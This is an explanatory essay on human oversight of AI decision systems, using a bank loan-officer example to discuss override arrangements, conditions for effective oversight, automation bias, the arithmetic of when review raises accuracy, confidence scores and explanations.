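# Human oversight of AI decisions through transparency, override, accountability and competence matching

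## What it means to put a human in the loop

Human oversight of AI is the practice of assigning people to monitor an AI system's decisions and step in when something is wrong. Banks, hospitals, police forces and welfare offices use it where software recommends or makes decisions about people. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, stress that oversight is deliberate. An organisation has to assign and train particular people to do it, and it works to the extent that harm becomes rarer or less severe.

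Suppose a bank uses an AI system to assess loan applications. A self-employed courier applies for a loan to replace her van. The system scores her as a poor risk, largely because her income fell sharply for four months last year, and recommends refusal. The recommendation goes to a loan officer, who must confirm or change it before the bank replies. A note further down the file, which the officer may or may not read, explains that she was on parental leave during those four months.

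The officer is the *overseer*, whose job is to check the system's decisions and who has some power to change them. An *override* replaces, reverses or stops an output. The courier is the *decision subject*, the person the decision is about. Under Article 3 of the EU AI Act, the *provider* develops the system and puts it on the market or into service under its own name, and the *deployer* uses it under its own authority. Here the provider is a software company and the deployer is the bank. Both affect what the officer can do, because the software company largely determines what appears on his screen and the bank sets how many files he has to clear in a day.

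### In the loop, on the loop, in command

The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) name three arrangements for oversight, and the Spanish government's open-data portal, datos.gob.es (2026), gives an example of each. With a *human in the loop*, a person must act on each decision before it takes effect. In a benefits office, the AI extracts data from a claimant's documents, checks them against other records and drafts a decision, which an employee then approves and signs. With a *human on the loop*, the AI acts by itself while a person watches and can step in. In a bank, the system blocks a suspicious payment at once, and an analyst can reverse the block. With a *human in command*, people decide what the AI may be used for. A company might let AI answer customers' emails but choose which questions it may answer, audit the results and suspend the system if the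 results are bad.

"In" and "on" are not very helpful words. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, replace them with a causal test, which amounts to asking what happens if the person does nothing. With a human in the loop, no decision is made until they contribute, whereas with a human on the loop, the AI's decision stands unless they intervene. If the loan officer is in the loop and falls ill, the courier's application waits on his desk. If the bank put him on the loop instead, she would receive the AI's refusal while he was away.

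Baum and Laux also separate kinds of on-the-loop oversight by when the person can act. Someone watching a live dashboard can stop the current decision, while someone who reads the logs every Friday can only get the system adjusted for later applicants. A person can also set limits in advance, for instance by forbidding automatic refusals above a certain sum. Every designer sets limits in some sense, so Baum and Laux count this as oversight only if the person can inspect how the deployed system behaves and revise the limits in response. Oversight of this kind comes close to what the Commission calls being in command.

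One person can hold several of these positions at once. In Baum and Laux's example of a self-driving car, the driver is in the loop for lane changes, because they must confirm each one, and on the loop for the route, because they can overrule the car's choice. Emergency braking happens too fast for anyone to correct, but the driver may be able to adjust its sensitivity beforehand.

Writers do not use the labels consistently. Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025), in *AI and Human Oversight*, match each arrangement to a level of risk, with people in the loop for high and medium risks and on the loop for low ones. Their example of a human in command is a researcher who approves, modifies or rejects an AI's predictions of safety problems in a clinical trial, but by the causal test that researcher is in the loop. The person's actual task is a more reliable guide than the organisation's label.

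A gate also doesn't guarantee that anyone is deciding. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, argues in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that if an overseer accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it, the process is in effect automated. Ben Wagner, a social scientist who studies technology policy, has called this "quasi-automation". The EDPS's example is a tool that Durham police in England introduced in 2017 to rate suspects' risk of reoffending. Officers had the final say over custody or rehabilitation, but they frequently followed the rating. Baum and Laux note that the EU's Court of Justice held, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision. So in law, the courier's score may already count as the decision before the officer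 opens her file.

### What people expect from an overseer

Many people are uneasy about leaving such decisions to software. Consumer Reports' *Artificial Intelligence in Financial Services 2025 Survey* (2026) covered 4,073 US adults. Only 20% would be at least somewhat comfortable with AI that approves or denies mortgages, while 62% would accept AI that flags fraud and freezes accounts. When asked for the biggest risks of AI in finance, 45% picked errors, the most common answer. Three-quarters were at least somewhat concerned about bias or unfair treatment, and 74% strongly agreed that companies should tell them when AI is involved. Attitudes seem milder among those who knew they had been through an automated credit decision, of whom 37% felt positive about it and 34% negative.

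Global Government Forum's *License to build* reports similar worries in Britain. In a 2025 survey by the Ada Lovelace and Alan Turing institutes, overreliance on technology was the most common concern about AI in three uses: assessing cancer risk, deciding who is eligible for welfare, and recognising faces for the police. People also increasingly ask for clear ways to appeal when something goes wrong.

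A human overseer is supposed to address several of these worries at once. In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) distinguish the roles an overseer can have. An overseer may be there to correct errors, to counteract bias, or to fit a general rule to an unusual situation, such as the parental leave. The overseer may also be there to give reasons for the outcome, to be accountable for it, or to protect the dignity of the person it affects by letting them be heard by another human being.

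An overseer can do one of these jobs well and fail at another. An officer who listens to the courier for twenty minutes and then confirms a mistaken refusal has treated her with respect but has not corrected the error. A second computer program that caught the mistake would have corrected it without showing her that respect. Evidence that overseers do one job well is therefore little evidence that they do the others well, and an organisation that wants a person in the loop ought to know which job it wants that person to do.

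The hope for fairer treatment looks especially doubtful in lending. The EDPS describes experiments by the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, with 1,400 professionals in human resources and credit. Some received advice from an AI system designed to reduce bias, and others from a system without that design. The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair advice than the unfair advice, and they tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness. Even an attentive, well-informed overseer can have priorities that conflict with the applicant's interests.

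### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

*Designing for Responsible Trust in AI Systems* (Liao and Sundar, 2022) separates three ideas that discussions of oversight often confuse. *Trust* is an attitude, the judgement that one can depend on something when vulnerable. *Reliance* is behaviour, what a person does with the output. *Trustworthiness* is a property of the system and covers its ability, whether its process is sound, and whether its makers built it with good intentions.

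Trustworthiness, trust and reliance can each be present without the others. The officer may distrust the system and still confirm its recommendations because he has sixty files to finish and each takes a quarter of an hour to read. Liao and Sundar, drawing on earlier research on automation, list workload, time pressure, perceived risk and self-confidence among the factors that affect whether trust leads to reliance. A bank therefore can't learn how its officers use the system by surveying their trust in it. Officers infer trustworthiness from cues such as a confidence score, a tidy explanation or a polished interface, and some of those cues are poor evidence.

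The aim is for overseers to rely on an AI system as much as its accuracy warrants, so raising or lowering their trust is not a sensible goal in itself. Suppose the system's recommendations are right in 90 files out of 100. An officer who confirms everything makes 90 correct decisions. An officer who overrides 20 recommendations, catching 8 of the 10 errors but also reversing 12 correct recommendations, makes 86. The applicants as a group would have done better without the second officer's review, even though he caught most of the errors.

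Liao and Sundar divide a good fit between trust and trustworthiness into three parts. *Calibration* means that trust matches trustworthiness overall. *Resolution* means that trust changes when trustworthiness changes, so an officer becomes warier if the system gets worse after an update. *Specificity* means distinguishing between the parts of a system, since this one may be good at judging salaried applicants and poor at judging couriers whose income varies. An officer whose trust is right on average but not specific would still accept the system's refusal of the courier.

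*Overreliance* is following the AI when it is wrong, and *underreliance* is rejecting it when it is right. When the AI recommends refusing a loan, the bank can see underreliance much more easily than overreliance. If the officer overrides a sound refusal and the borrower defaults, the bank records the loss, and the officer's name is on the file. If he confirms a mistaken refusal, no record shows that the applicant would have repaid. An officer who learns from this feedback will learn to confirm refusals.

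*Automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of looking for and weighing evidence oneself, is one cause of overreliance. The officer who sees "refuse", finds it plausible and stops reading before the note about parental leave shows this bias, even though he could have read on. He would show it even if the refusal were correct, so the bias can go unnoticed for a long time when the system is usually right. Time pressure makes it worse, according to aviation research cited by the EDPS.

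Expertise does not stop people from following an AI's wrong suggestions. The EDPS describes a 2023 experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI. Their accuracy fell significantly when the suggestion was wrong, even among the experienced readers. Better systems do not obviously help either. Datos.gob.es points out that the pressure to stop supervising a system grows as it becomes more accurate, yet a small error rate can still mean many errors. At 99% accuracy, a lender with 200,000 applications a year gets 2,000 of them wrong.

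### Bainbridge and the ironies of automation

Engineers and psychologists faced the problem of human oversight in cockpits, nuclear plants and factories before it arose with AI. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) traces the phrase "human in the loop" to several lines of work that have since merged. In aviation, the person is there to prevent harm. In autonomous weapons, the person authorises an action. In machine learning, people's feedback helps to train the model.

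The classic statement of the difficulty is *Ironies of Automation* (1983), by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who wrote about process plants, with some examples from flight decks. She observed that designers regard the human operator as unreliable and so automate whatever they can. The operator keeps the tasks that nobody worked out how to automate, an arbitrary collection that includes the hardest ones. The two remaining duties are, broadly, to watch the automatic system and to take over when it fails.

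Taking over from a machine requires skills that fade without use. A practised operator brings a process to a new level with a few smooth actions, while an unpractised one overshoots and sends it swinging around the target. After months of only watching a machine, a practised operator becomes an unpractised one. Operators also tend to have to take over when the process is behaving abnormally and needs more skill than usual. Those who ran plants by hand would arrive a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing, but someone who has to act quickly after an alarm has no time to do this. Bainbridge also worried about the next generation, since the people monitoring machines in her day were former manual operators relying on skills that their successors would never acquire.

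Vigilance studies have shown that even highly motivated people cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Plants tried to keep operators attentive by making them write a log, but people can write numbers down without noticing what they are. Bainbridge described a more basic problem, writing that the human monitor "has been given an impossible task." Managers install the computer because it does the job better than the operator, then ask the operator to check it. The operator can only judge whether the computer's decisions look acceptable, using the same judgement that managers considered inadequate for the job.

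The argument about emergencies applies less to a loan officer, since a loan file can usually wait an hour while he thinks. The fading of skill applies fully if he stops assessing applications from scratch. The impossible task applies where he and the system look at the same information and the system uses it better, but not where he knows something the system doesn't, such as what the note in the courier's file means. Mitchell and colleagues extend the argument to AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps and ask the user's permission along the way. Users who face a stream of such requests stop paying close attention to what they approve, and with continued use they lose some of the skill they would need to judge it.

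### Four principles

Four design principles respond to these difficulties. *Transparency* means the overseer can see what the system did and on what basis, so the officer learns that four months of low income drove the score. *Control* means the overseer has the time and authority to change the result, as well as an override button. *Accountability* means an identifiable person or organisation answers for the decision, and the courier has somewhere to take a complaint. *Competence matching* means giving each decision to the person or the AI, whichever judges it better, and giving oversight to people with the skill for it. Bainbridge pointed out that giving people and machines the tasks each does best is not enough, because it ignores how the two work together and how the person stays skilled.

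Other authors sort these requirements differently. *Toward Safe and Responsible AI Agents* (2026) has three pillars, transparency, accountability and trustworthiness, and places human intervention under trustworthiness. Gaube and colleagues sort the requirements by whether the work has to happen in the people, the technology or the organisation. The EDPS takes four conditions for effective oversight from the philosopher Sarah Sterz and colleagues. One of them, that the overseer should have fitting intentions, has no principle of its own in the scheme used here. The scheme covers it only through accountability, by assuming that people who must answer for a decision will care whether it is right. The lending professionals who put their company first are a reason to doubt that assumption, at least when people answer to the company.

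## When human oversight counts as effective

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) take an overseer's main job to be reducing risk. They consider an overseer effective if and only if the person meets four conditions for doing this reliably. The person must have *causal power* (some action they can take would prevent the harm), *epistemic access* (they know about the danger and the action), *self-control* (they can go through with the action) and *fitting intentions* (they want to).

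### The four conditions

Causal power means that the overseer can establish "a sufficient causal connection to the relevant aspect of the world". Suppose the loan officer reads the courier's file, sees the mistake and clicks "override", but the bank's software logs the click and sends the refusal anyway. He is attentive, knows what is wrong and wants to fix it, but he lacks the power to change the decision. Sterz and colleagues call this a pseudo-option and give the example of a stop button that doesn't work. An unattractive option, such as halting an entire production line, is still a real one. How much power the overseer needs depends on the system's use. A factory robot may need a stop button, while for a tool that assesses university applications it may be enough that the overseer can disregard the output and report problems to the provider. Managers can also keep overseers from using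 a working override. Advisers in Polish job centres had the authority to change an algorithm's classification of job seekers, but the EDPS reports that some local managers discouraged or prohibited them from doing so.

Epistemic access means knowing enough about the situation in which one is making a decision. If the officer's screen shows only "risk class 7" and a list of variable codes, he can override the result but can't tell whether he should. He needs to know roughly what the system is doing, how it can go wrong, what he can do about it and what would happen if he did. Some of this knowledge is social, such as why a new parent's income might drop for four months. He doesn't need complete knowledge, only enough to do the job.

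Self-control means that the overseer can choose any of the available courses of action and follow through. Hitting a stop button by reflex still counts as self-controlled. But the job itself can take self-control away. Sterz and colleagues describe someone overseeing a fleet of autonomous vehicles, a task so dull that a normal person's mind inevitably wanders. Severe lack of sleep has a similar effect.

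Fitting intentions are those that suit the role, so an overseer should want to reduce risk while giving proper weight to other people's interests. Suppose the bank pays the officer by the file. He could read the courier's file, understand it and override the refusal, but he confirms it in forty seconds because the next file earns him more. Something similar happened in Robodebt, Australia's automated scheme for recovering welfare overpayments. According to the EDPS, staff had the theoretical power and the understanding to override its debt notices, but performance targets rewarded them for volume. An overseer's intentions can also be malicious. A racist overseeing university admissions could meet the other three conditions and use the override to push down applicants of colour.

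Real failures do not always fall under one condition. In 2018 an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while its safety driver was watching a television show on her phone. Monotony may have worn down her ability to pay attention, or she may have stopped wanting to do the job. Sterz and colleagues acknowledge the same ambiguity in "learned carelessness", where people who have watched a reliable system for a long time stop checking it. The distinction matters because a better-designed job might restore someone's attention, while unsuitable intentions call for different incentives or a different person.

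The conditions also come in degrees, expressed by the words "sufficient" and "fitting". Sterz and colleagues keep these words vague on purpose, since a stop button that is enough in one setting may be useless in another, and they do not specify how much effectiveness each setting requires. A bank can therefore use the list to find out what its officer lacks, but not to show that he is good enough.

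### How the conditions fit the four principles

Transparency mainly supports epistemic access and control mainly supports causal power, but the match is inexact. An officer who sees every factor behind a score still lacks epistemic access if he doesn't understand credit. Too little time counts here as a failure of control, but it usually limits his understanding before it limits his power to act.

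Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave competence off their list of four conditions for effective oversight. A competent person knows what to do and is able to do it, and the four conditions already cover most of that. They therefore address the part of competence matching that concerns choosing skilled overseers, but not the part that concerns dividing cases between the person and the AI, because they describe only the overseer and don't compare the two.

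In their account, accountability can strengthen or weaken the conditions for effective oversight. An officer who expects to explain his decisions may read more carefully. But if he has to file a report whenever he overrides the system, he may let a refusal stand that he believes is wrong.

Sterz and colleagues argue that a person is morally responsible for an outcome if and only if they have causal power, epistemic access and self-control with regard to it. An effective overseer is a morally responsible person with fitting intentions. On this account, an officer whose override button doesn't work lacks causal power and so is not morally responsible for the courier's refusal, even if his job description makes him answerable for it.

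### Judging oversight by its results

Gaube and colleagues expect overseers to intervene when professional judgement, established criteria or the law require it. They measure success by a reduction in harm, which is a different kind of test. An officer might appear to meet all four of Sterz's conditions and still make the bank's decisions worse, because the software assesses credit better than he does. Sterz and colleagues could fairly reply that such an officer lacks sufficient epistemic access, but then nobody can be sure his access is sufficient without checking the results.

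Gaube and colleagues describe three ways oversight can be effective, each more demanding than the last. In *handover*, people take over when the AI fails or reaches the limit of its competence, as when the loan system breaks down and officers assess applications by hand. In *error detection*, they identify bad outputs and decide whether to override them. In *synergy*, they intervene on wrong outputs and rely on right ones well enough that the person and the AI together do better than either alone. Only the definition of synergy explicitly includes the harm that overseers cause by intervening.

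Gaube and colleagues also divide oversight into at least three layers. Their main example is an AI tool that looks for bleeding in brain scans. In the *real-time* layer, a radiologist corrects the report for one patient. In the *systemic* layer, someone tracks the tool's performance over many scans and has it retrained if it gets worse. In the *compliance* layer, a compliance officer enforces legal and contractual obligations and can order the retraining if necessary. The layers need to communicate, since a radiologist who notices a pattern of errors usually can't repair the model.

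Oversight at the systemic layer can reveal errors that are nearly invisible in individual cases. If the loan system marks down everyone who has taken parental leave, an officer who sees one such file a month will probably not notice, but an analyst comparing refusal rates across 5,000 files has a much better chance. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* describes an experiment in which physicians seemed to find malfunctions hard to detect, and suggests that hospitals and developers with monitoring tools may be better placed to find them than doctors treating patients under time pressure.

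Adding overseers does not necessarily make a system safer. When Gaube and colleagues applied their framework to a hiring system, they found a risk that neither of its two designated overseers would end up responsible.

### When review raises accuracy

An overseer improves accuracy when they remove more errors than they add. Let *e* be the AI's error rate. The *catch rate*, *h*, is the share of the AI's wrong outputs that the overseer detects and corrects. The *false override rate*, *f*, is the share of the AI's correct outputs that the overseer wrongly changes.

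After review, correct decisions come from two places. The AI gets a share 1 − *e* right, and the overseer leaves a share 1 − *f* of those alone. The AI gets a share *e* wrong, and the overseer corrects a share *h* of those. So:

accuracy after review = (1 − *e*)(1 − *f*) + *eh*

Without review, accuracy is 1 − *e*. Subtracting that from the line above leaves *eh* − (1 − *e*)*f*, so review raises accuracy only if:

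*eh* > (1 − *e*)*f*

The left side counts the errors the overseer removes, and the right side counts those the overseer introduces. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) applies the same accounting to overriding votes among AI outputs and calls the two quantities rescues and regressions. It also counts overrides that replace one wrong answer with another, which leave accuracy unchanged and can't occur when the only options are to approve or refuse.

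Suppose an officer catches half of the AI's errors and wrongly changes 3% of its correct outputs, so *h* = 0.5 and *f* = 0.03. Over 1,000 decisions, the results depend heavily on how good the AI is:

| AI's error rate | Right without review | Errors caught | Right outputs changed | Right after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 900 | 50 | 27 | 923 |
| 5% | 950 | 25 | 28.5 | 946.5 |
| 2% | 980 | 10 | 29.4 | 960.6 |

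The officer is equally good in every row, but a better AI leaves him fewer errors to catch and more correct outputs to spoil. His review breaks even when the AI's error rate is *e* = *f*/(*h* + *f*), here about 5.7%. Below that rate, his review makes the bank's decisions less accurate. However good the AI becomes, accuracy after his review stays below 97%, because he spoils 3% of the AI's correct outputs.

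Overseers need to be much more accurate as AI improves. If the AI is wrong 2% of the time, an overseer who catches half the errors must wrongly override no more than about one in 100 correct outputs to avoid adding more errors than they remove. If the AI is wrong 0.1% of the time, the limit is about one in 2,000.

Judging every case afresh doesn't solve the problem. In an example from *Human oversight of AI*, an article in the psychology magazine In-Mind, an AI tool diagnoses 90% of patients correctly and doctors diagnose 80% correctly. Suppose there are only two possible diagnoses, the doctors' mistakes are unrelated to the AI's, and the doctors' view prevails whenever they disagree. The doctors then correct 80% of the AI's errors but overturn 20% of its correct diagnoses, which leaves 800 correct diagnoses in 1,000, the same as without the AI. To do better than the AI, they have to know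 when to disagree with it, which is harder than forming their own diagnosis.

Real overseers' catch and false override rates vary. An officer might override less as he learns that the system is good, but In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse* gives reasons to doubt that he will do so enough. People responsible for a decision want to contribute to it, and they tend to underestimate an AI's accuracy even after seeing the figures.

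The catch rate may fall as well. Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, write accuracy after review as 1 − *p*(1 − *q*), which is the formula above with *p* as the error rate, *q* as the catch rate and no false overrides. Review can't lower accuracy in this model, but *q* depends on the reviewer's effort. They prove that if pay depends only on final accuracy, the pay needed to sustain a given effort grows without limit as the AI's errors become rarer. When the AI is nearly always right, a reviewer who approves everything scores almost as well as a careful one. They propose planting errors and paying a bonus for correcting them, so that the reward for effort no longer depends on how often the AI fails.

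### When one mistake is worse than the other

So far every mistake has counted the same. If leaving a wrong output in place does harm *M*, and changing a right one does harm *R*, review reduces harm when *ehM* > (1 − *e*)*fR*. At a 2% error rate, the officer catches 10 errors and introduces about 29, so his review reduces harm only if a missed error is at least roughly three times as harmful as a false override. That seems plausible when a missed error is an undetected brain haemorrhage and a false override is an unnecessary second scan.

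In lending, whether human oversight is effective depends on whose harm counts. If a refusal is mistaken, the courier loses her van and perhaps her work, but if the officer reverses a sound refusal, the bank loses the money it lends. The bank could therefore decide that the officer's review isn't worth having, even though applicants would say it is.

The officer's time also costs money. According to *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026), review is worthwhile if *q* < 1 − *r* − *c*/*L*, where *q* is now the probability that the output is correct, *r* is the probability of an error after review, *c* is the cost of the review and *L* is the loss from an error. If the AI is right 90% of the time and an officer raises that to 92.3%, the review has to cost less than 2.3% of the loss from an error. A £10 review is therefore worthwhile only if an error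 would cost more than about £435. Because *r*, *c* and *L* vary between types of decision, no single confidence threshold suits them all.

### Sensitivity and threshold

An officer who catches more errors than his colleague may be better at spotting them, or he may just object more often. *Signal detection theory*, which psychologists use to study decisions based on uncertain evidence, separates these two explanations. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies it to overseers.

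Each file gives the officer a stronger or weaker impression that something is wrong with the AI's output. Wrong outputs give stronger impressions on average, but the two groups overlap, and some perfectly good recommendations look odd. The officer overrides when the impression passes a certain threshold. His *sensitivity*, written *d′*, is the distance between the average impressions from wrong and right outputs, measured in standard deviations. His *response bias*, *c*, describes where he puts the threshold. In the simplest version of the theory, both groups of impressions follow normal curves of equal width, and:

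*d′* = *z*(*h*) − *z*(*f*)

*c* = −½[*z*(*h*) + *z*(*f*)]

The function *z* converts a rate into standard deviations on the normal curve. When *c* is zero, the threshold is midway between the two averages, and when *c* is positive, the officer wants more evidence before he overrides.

Wixted (2026), in *Signal Detection Theory*, shows how a simple accuracy score can mislead. In his example, two people try to recognise faces they have seen before. One correctly recognises 84% of the old faces and mistakes 16% of the new ones for old, while the other has rates of 98% and 50%. Their overall scores are 84% and 74%, yet both have a *d′* of 2, which means they distinguish old faces from new ones equally well. The second person scores lower because they say yes more readily.

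The loan officer with *h* = 0.5 and *f* = 0.03 has a *d′* of about 1.9 and a *c* of about 0.9, so he is already fairly reluctant to override. If his manager told him to be more critical and he moved his threshold to the midpoint, he would catch 83% of errors instead of 50%, but he would also spoil 17% of correct outputs instead of 3%. With an AI that is wrong 10% of the time, right decisions would drop from 923 to about 826 per 1,000, although a manager who counted only the errors caught would think oversight had improved.

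The best threshold for overriding the AI depends on how often it errs. According to a formula in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), if missing an error and overriding a correct output are equally harmful, the officer should override only when the evidence is at least (1 − *e*)/*e* times as likely to appear when the output is wrong as when it is right, where *e* is the AI's error rate. That ratio is 9 when the AI errs in 10% of cases and 49 when it errs in 2%. If missing an error is ten times as harmful as overriding a correct output, the threshold at a 2% error rate falls from 49 to 4.9.

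If missing an error is as bad as changing a correct output, the same officer using the ideal threshold for a 2% error rate would catch only about 13% of the errors and change roughly one correct output in 760. The bank would get about 981 decisions out of 1,000 right, compared with 961 under his old threshold and 980 with no review. The losses in the table therefore come from a threshold that suited a worse AI, and a stricter one would prevent them. But even the ideal threshold gains the bank only about one decision in a thousand. A larger gain would require an officer who is better at telling right outputs from wrong ones. Training on examples of the system's errors can help with that, while instructions and incentives may only move the threshold.

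The way an AI presents its advice can move people's thresholds too. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) asked 290 people to judge whether a theme was present in sets of 16 words, either alone or with help from an AI calibrated to be right 70% of the time. People who saw the AI's recommendation needed less evidence to say that a theme was present than people who worked alone. Those who could explore the evidence without a recommendation had roughly the same threshold as those who worked alone. Accuracy and sensitivity did not differ significantly between the groups. People who knew more about the task were more sensitive, but their knowledge had no effect on their thresholds. Participants were looking for themes, not for AI errors, so the experiment is indirect evidence about oversight. Still, a bank that compared two screen designs by accuracy alone could miss a difference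 in the kinds of mistakes its officers make.

All these calculations assume that someone can tell which outputs are wrong. The bank can partly check accuracy by seeing whether the people it lends to repay. Unfairness is harder to check. Langer and colleagues point out that someone has to choose a standard of fairness before anyone can measure how well overseers detect unfairness. One standard might require equal approval rates for applicants with and without recent parental leave, while another might require the same answer for people who are equally likely to repay. An override that corrects an unfair refusal under the first standard could be a false override under the second, so the officer's catch rate would change with the standard even if his decisions stayed the same.

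## Transparency, or what the overseer is shown

The bank could be transparent about refusing the courier's application in several ways. It could tell her that an AI system assessed it, or give its officers a document on where the system tends to go wrong. It could also show the officer how confident the system is in its recommendation, or explain which facts led to it. People call all four transparency, but they help different people.

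The officer already knows that AI was involved, so telling the courier mainly helps her, because she can then ask for a person to look at her file again.

Documenting the system's limits helps the bank decide whether to buy it and helps the officer plan his reviews before he opens any file. If the document gives an accuracy of 94% for salaried applicants and 75% for self-employed ones, he knows to spend more time on the self-employed. The wording also affects how readily people accept the system's advice. *Investigating choices regarding the accuracy-transparency trade-off of AI-based systems across contexts* (Hunsicker, König and Langer, 2025) describes an experiment by Kim and Song in which people accepted more of an AI's advice when they read that it was 80% accurate than when they read that it was wrong 20% of the time, and accepted the most when they got no figure. *Warning people about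 the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute) reports medical experiments in which warnings about possible errors made people less likely to pick up an AI's biases.

Confidence scores and explanations each concern a single output and mainly serve the overseer. An explanation can also show the courier what she could change, and the law sometimes entitles her to one. Engineers use explanations to find faults in the system.

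### Confidence scores

A confidence score is the system's estimate of the probability that its output is right. The scores are *calibrated* if they match the results, so that 85% of the recommendations made with 85% confidence turn out to be right. Suppose the bank's system is right in 900 files out of 1,000 and its calibrated scores fall into three groups:

| Confidence shown | Files | Right | Wrong |
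|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 600 | 582 | 18 |
| 85% | 300 | 255 | 45 |
| 63% | 100 | 63 | 37 |

An officer with time to read 100 files closely would find about 10 errors if he picked the files at random, and 37 if he picked the group in which the system was least confident. But he would then miss the 18 errors in the most confident group. The courier's refusal could easily be one of them, because the system doesn't use the note about parental leave, so the note can't lower its confidence.

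A calibrated score can still be useless. If the system were right 90% of the time and showed 90% beside every file, it would be perfectly calibrated, but the scores would not help the officer choose which files to read. A badly calibrated score, by contrast, can be informative to someone who knows how to correct it. *Learning to Trust* (2026) describes an experiment with a simulated AI whose scores ran too high, so the paper puts the best cut-off for believing it at 0.75 instead of 0.5. An ideal observer who used that cut-off could tell right outputs from wrong ones 97% of the time.

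Neural networks often give poorly calibrated scores, as *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) notes. Developers can correct the scores after training by comparing them with results on cases they have set aside. If outputs with a score of 95% were right only 85% of the time, the screen should show 85%. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, made this kind of correction for an AI that judged whether product reviews were positive or negative. In each set of 50 reviews in the study, seven of the AI's eight errors were in the half it was less confident about.

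A lender can't fully repeat that exercise, because without knowing whether refused applicants would have repaid, it can't check the scores on its refusals.

Even well-calibrated confidence scores do not reliably change what people do. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) reviews research finding that showing the AI's confidence helps people match their trust to its reliability, but is not enough on its own to improve joint decisions. The paper itself reports better decisions after adding a layer to the calibrated scores based on prospect theory, a psychological account of how people choose under risk. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, people answered questions with AI help, and the AI's confidence did not strongly predict whether they switched answers.

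### Three ways to explain a refusal

*Feature attribution* assigns each input fact a share of the output. Suppose the system gives a typical applicant an 88% chance of repaying and the courier 71%, and the bank requires 80%. An attribution might show that her income over the past year lowered the estimate by 14 points, her self-employment lowered it by 6, and her clean payment record raised it by 3. SHAP, a common method, measures how much adding each fact changes the prediction, averaged over the possible orders of adding the facts. LIME, another method, makes many slightly altered copies of the application, has the system score them, and fits a simple weighted sum to the scores. For images, the result is often a *saliency map*, which highlights the regions that mattered most.

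A *counterfactual explanation* describes a change that would have led to a different result. Suppose the courier normally earns £2,400 a month but received £900 in each of her four months of leave, so her average for the year is £1,900. Her explanation might read "approved if average monthly income were £250 higher". This helps the officer, who can work out that the leave lowered her average by £500 and that she would have passed without it.

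The courier can do less with it, because she can't change what she earned last year. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (Ji, 2026) describes how researchers moved from counterfactuals to *actionable recourse*, which covers only changes within the person's control, and then to asking whether the person has a feasible way to make those changes. The courier might be able to act on "Approved if the loan were £3,000 smaller", unless a cheaper van would be too small for her work. An application usually has several counterfactuals, and the system's designer chooses which ones people see.

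The screen could also show *similar past cases*, such as the two earlier applicants whose records most resemble hers and whether they repaid. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes experiments by Chen and colleagues in which non-experts judged census records or short biographies with an AI's help. Similar cases were the only type of explanation that improved their overall performance. On the census task, people who saw the most important features highlighted did worse than the control group. But similar cases could mislead in the courier's case, because if the system has no record of why her income fell, the applicants it matches her with may be people who lost their customers.

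### Whether explanations reveal errors

The case for giving explanations to overseers rests on three premises:

1. An explanation shows why the AI produced its output.
2. Seeing why reveals whether the output is wrong.
3. Overseers who see this correct more wrong outputs without changing more right ones.

If all three hold, explanations raise the catch rate without raising the false override rate. There are reasons to doubt each of them.

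Most explanations of complex systems are *post hoc*, meaning that a separate method produces them after the output and only approximates what happened inside. Different methods often give conflicting accounts of the same output (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026, *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*). An explanation can also look sensible with no real reasoning behind it. One experiment on predicting which students would drop out used a simulated AI whose answers were fixed in advance (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2026, *Not All Trust is the Same*). A simple rule picked the three facts about each student that best fitted the answer, whether it was right or wrong.

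Counterfactuals are easier to verify. The bank can enter the courier's application with £250 more income and see whether the system approves it. An approval would confirm that the extra income was enough, though it wouldn't reveal everything that counted against her.

Accurate explanations have exposed faulty models. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* describes a model that predicted deaths in intensive care, in which a visit from a priest was a strong predictor of imminent death. If a hospital changed its visiting arrangements, the model could misjudge patients' chances and lead staff to act too late or unnecessarily. But people found this fault by examining how the model worked in general, and an overseer with only one patient or loan file to review has a harder task.

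Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested that harder task in an experiment published in *JAMA* in 2023 and described in the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. They asked 457 hospital clinicians in 13 US states to diagnose the causes of acute respiratory failure from written cases with chest X-rays. According to *An Exploratory Study* (2026), some of the AI predictions they saw came from models the researchers had deliberately biased, for example against elderly or obese patients. Half the clinicians also saw image-based explanations of the predictions.

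Without AI, the clinicians' accuracy was 73.0%. The ordinary model raised it by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 points with explanations. The biased models lowered it by 11.3 points, or by 9.1 with explanations. Explanations may have helped clinicians using the biased models, but the difference was not statistically significant, with a confidence interval from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better. Even a 7.2-point improvement would not have offset the 11.3-point loss. Jabbour concluded that a clinician has to understand both the explanation and what it communicates. Highlighting a patch of lung does little to help a clinician who doesn't know what the highlighting would look like if the model were wrong.

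### Whether explanations improve overrides

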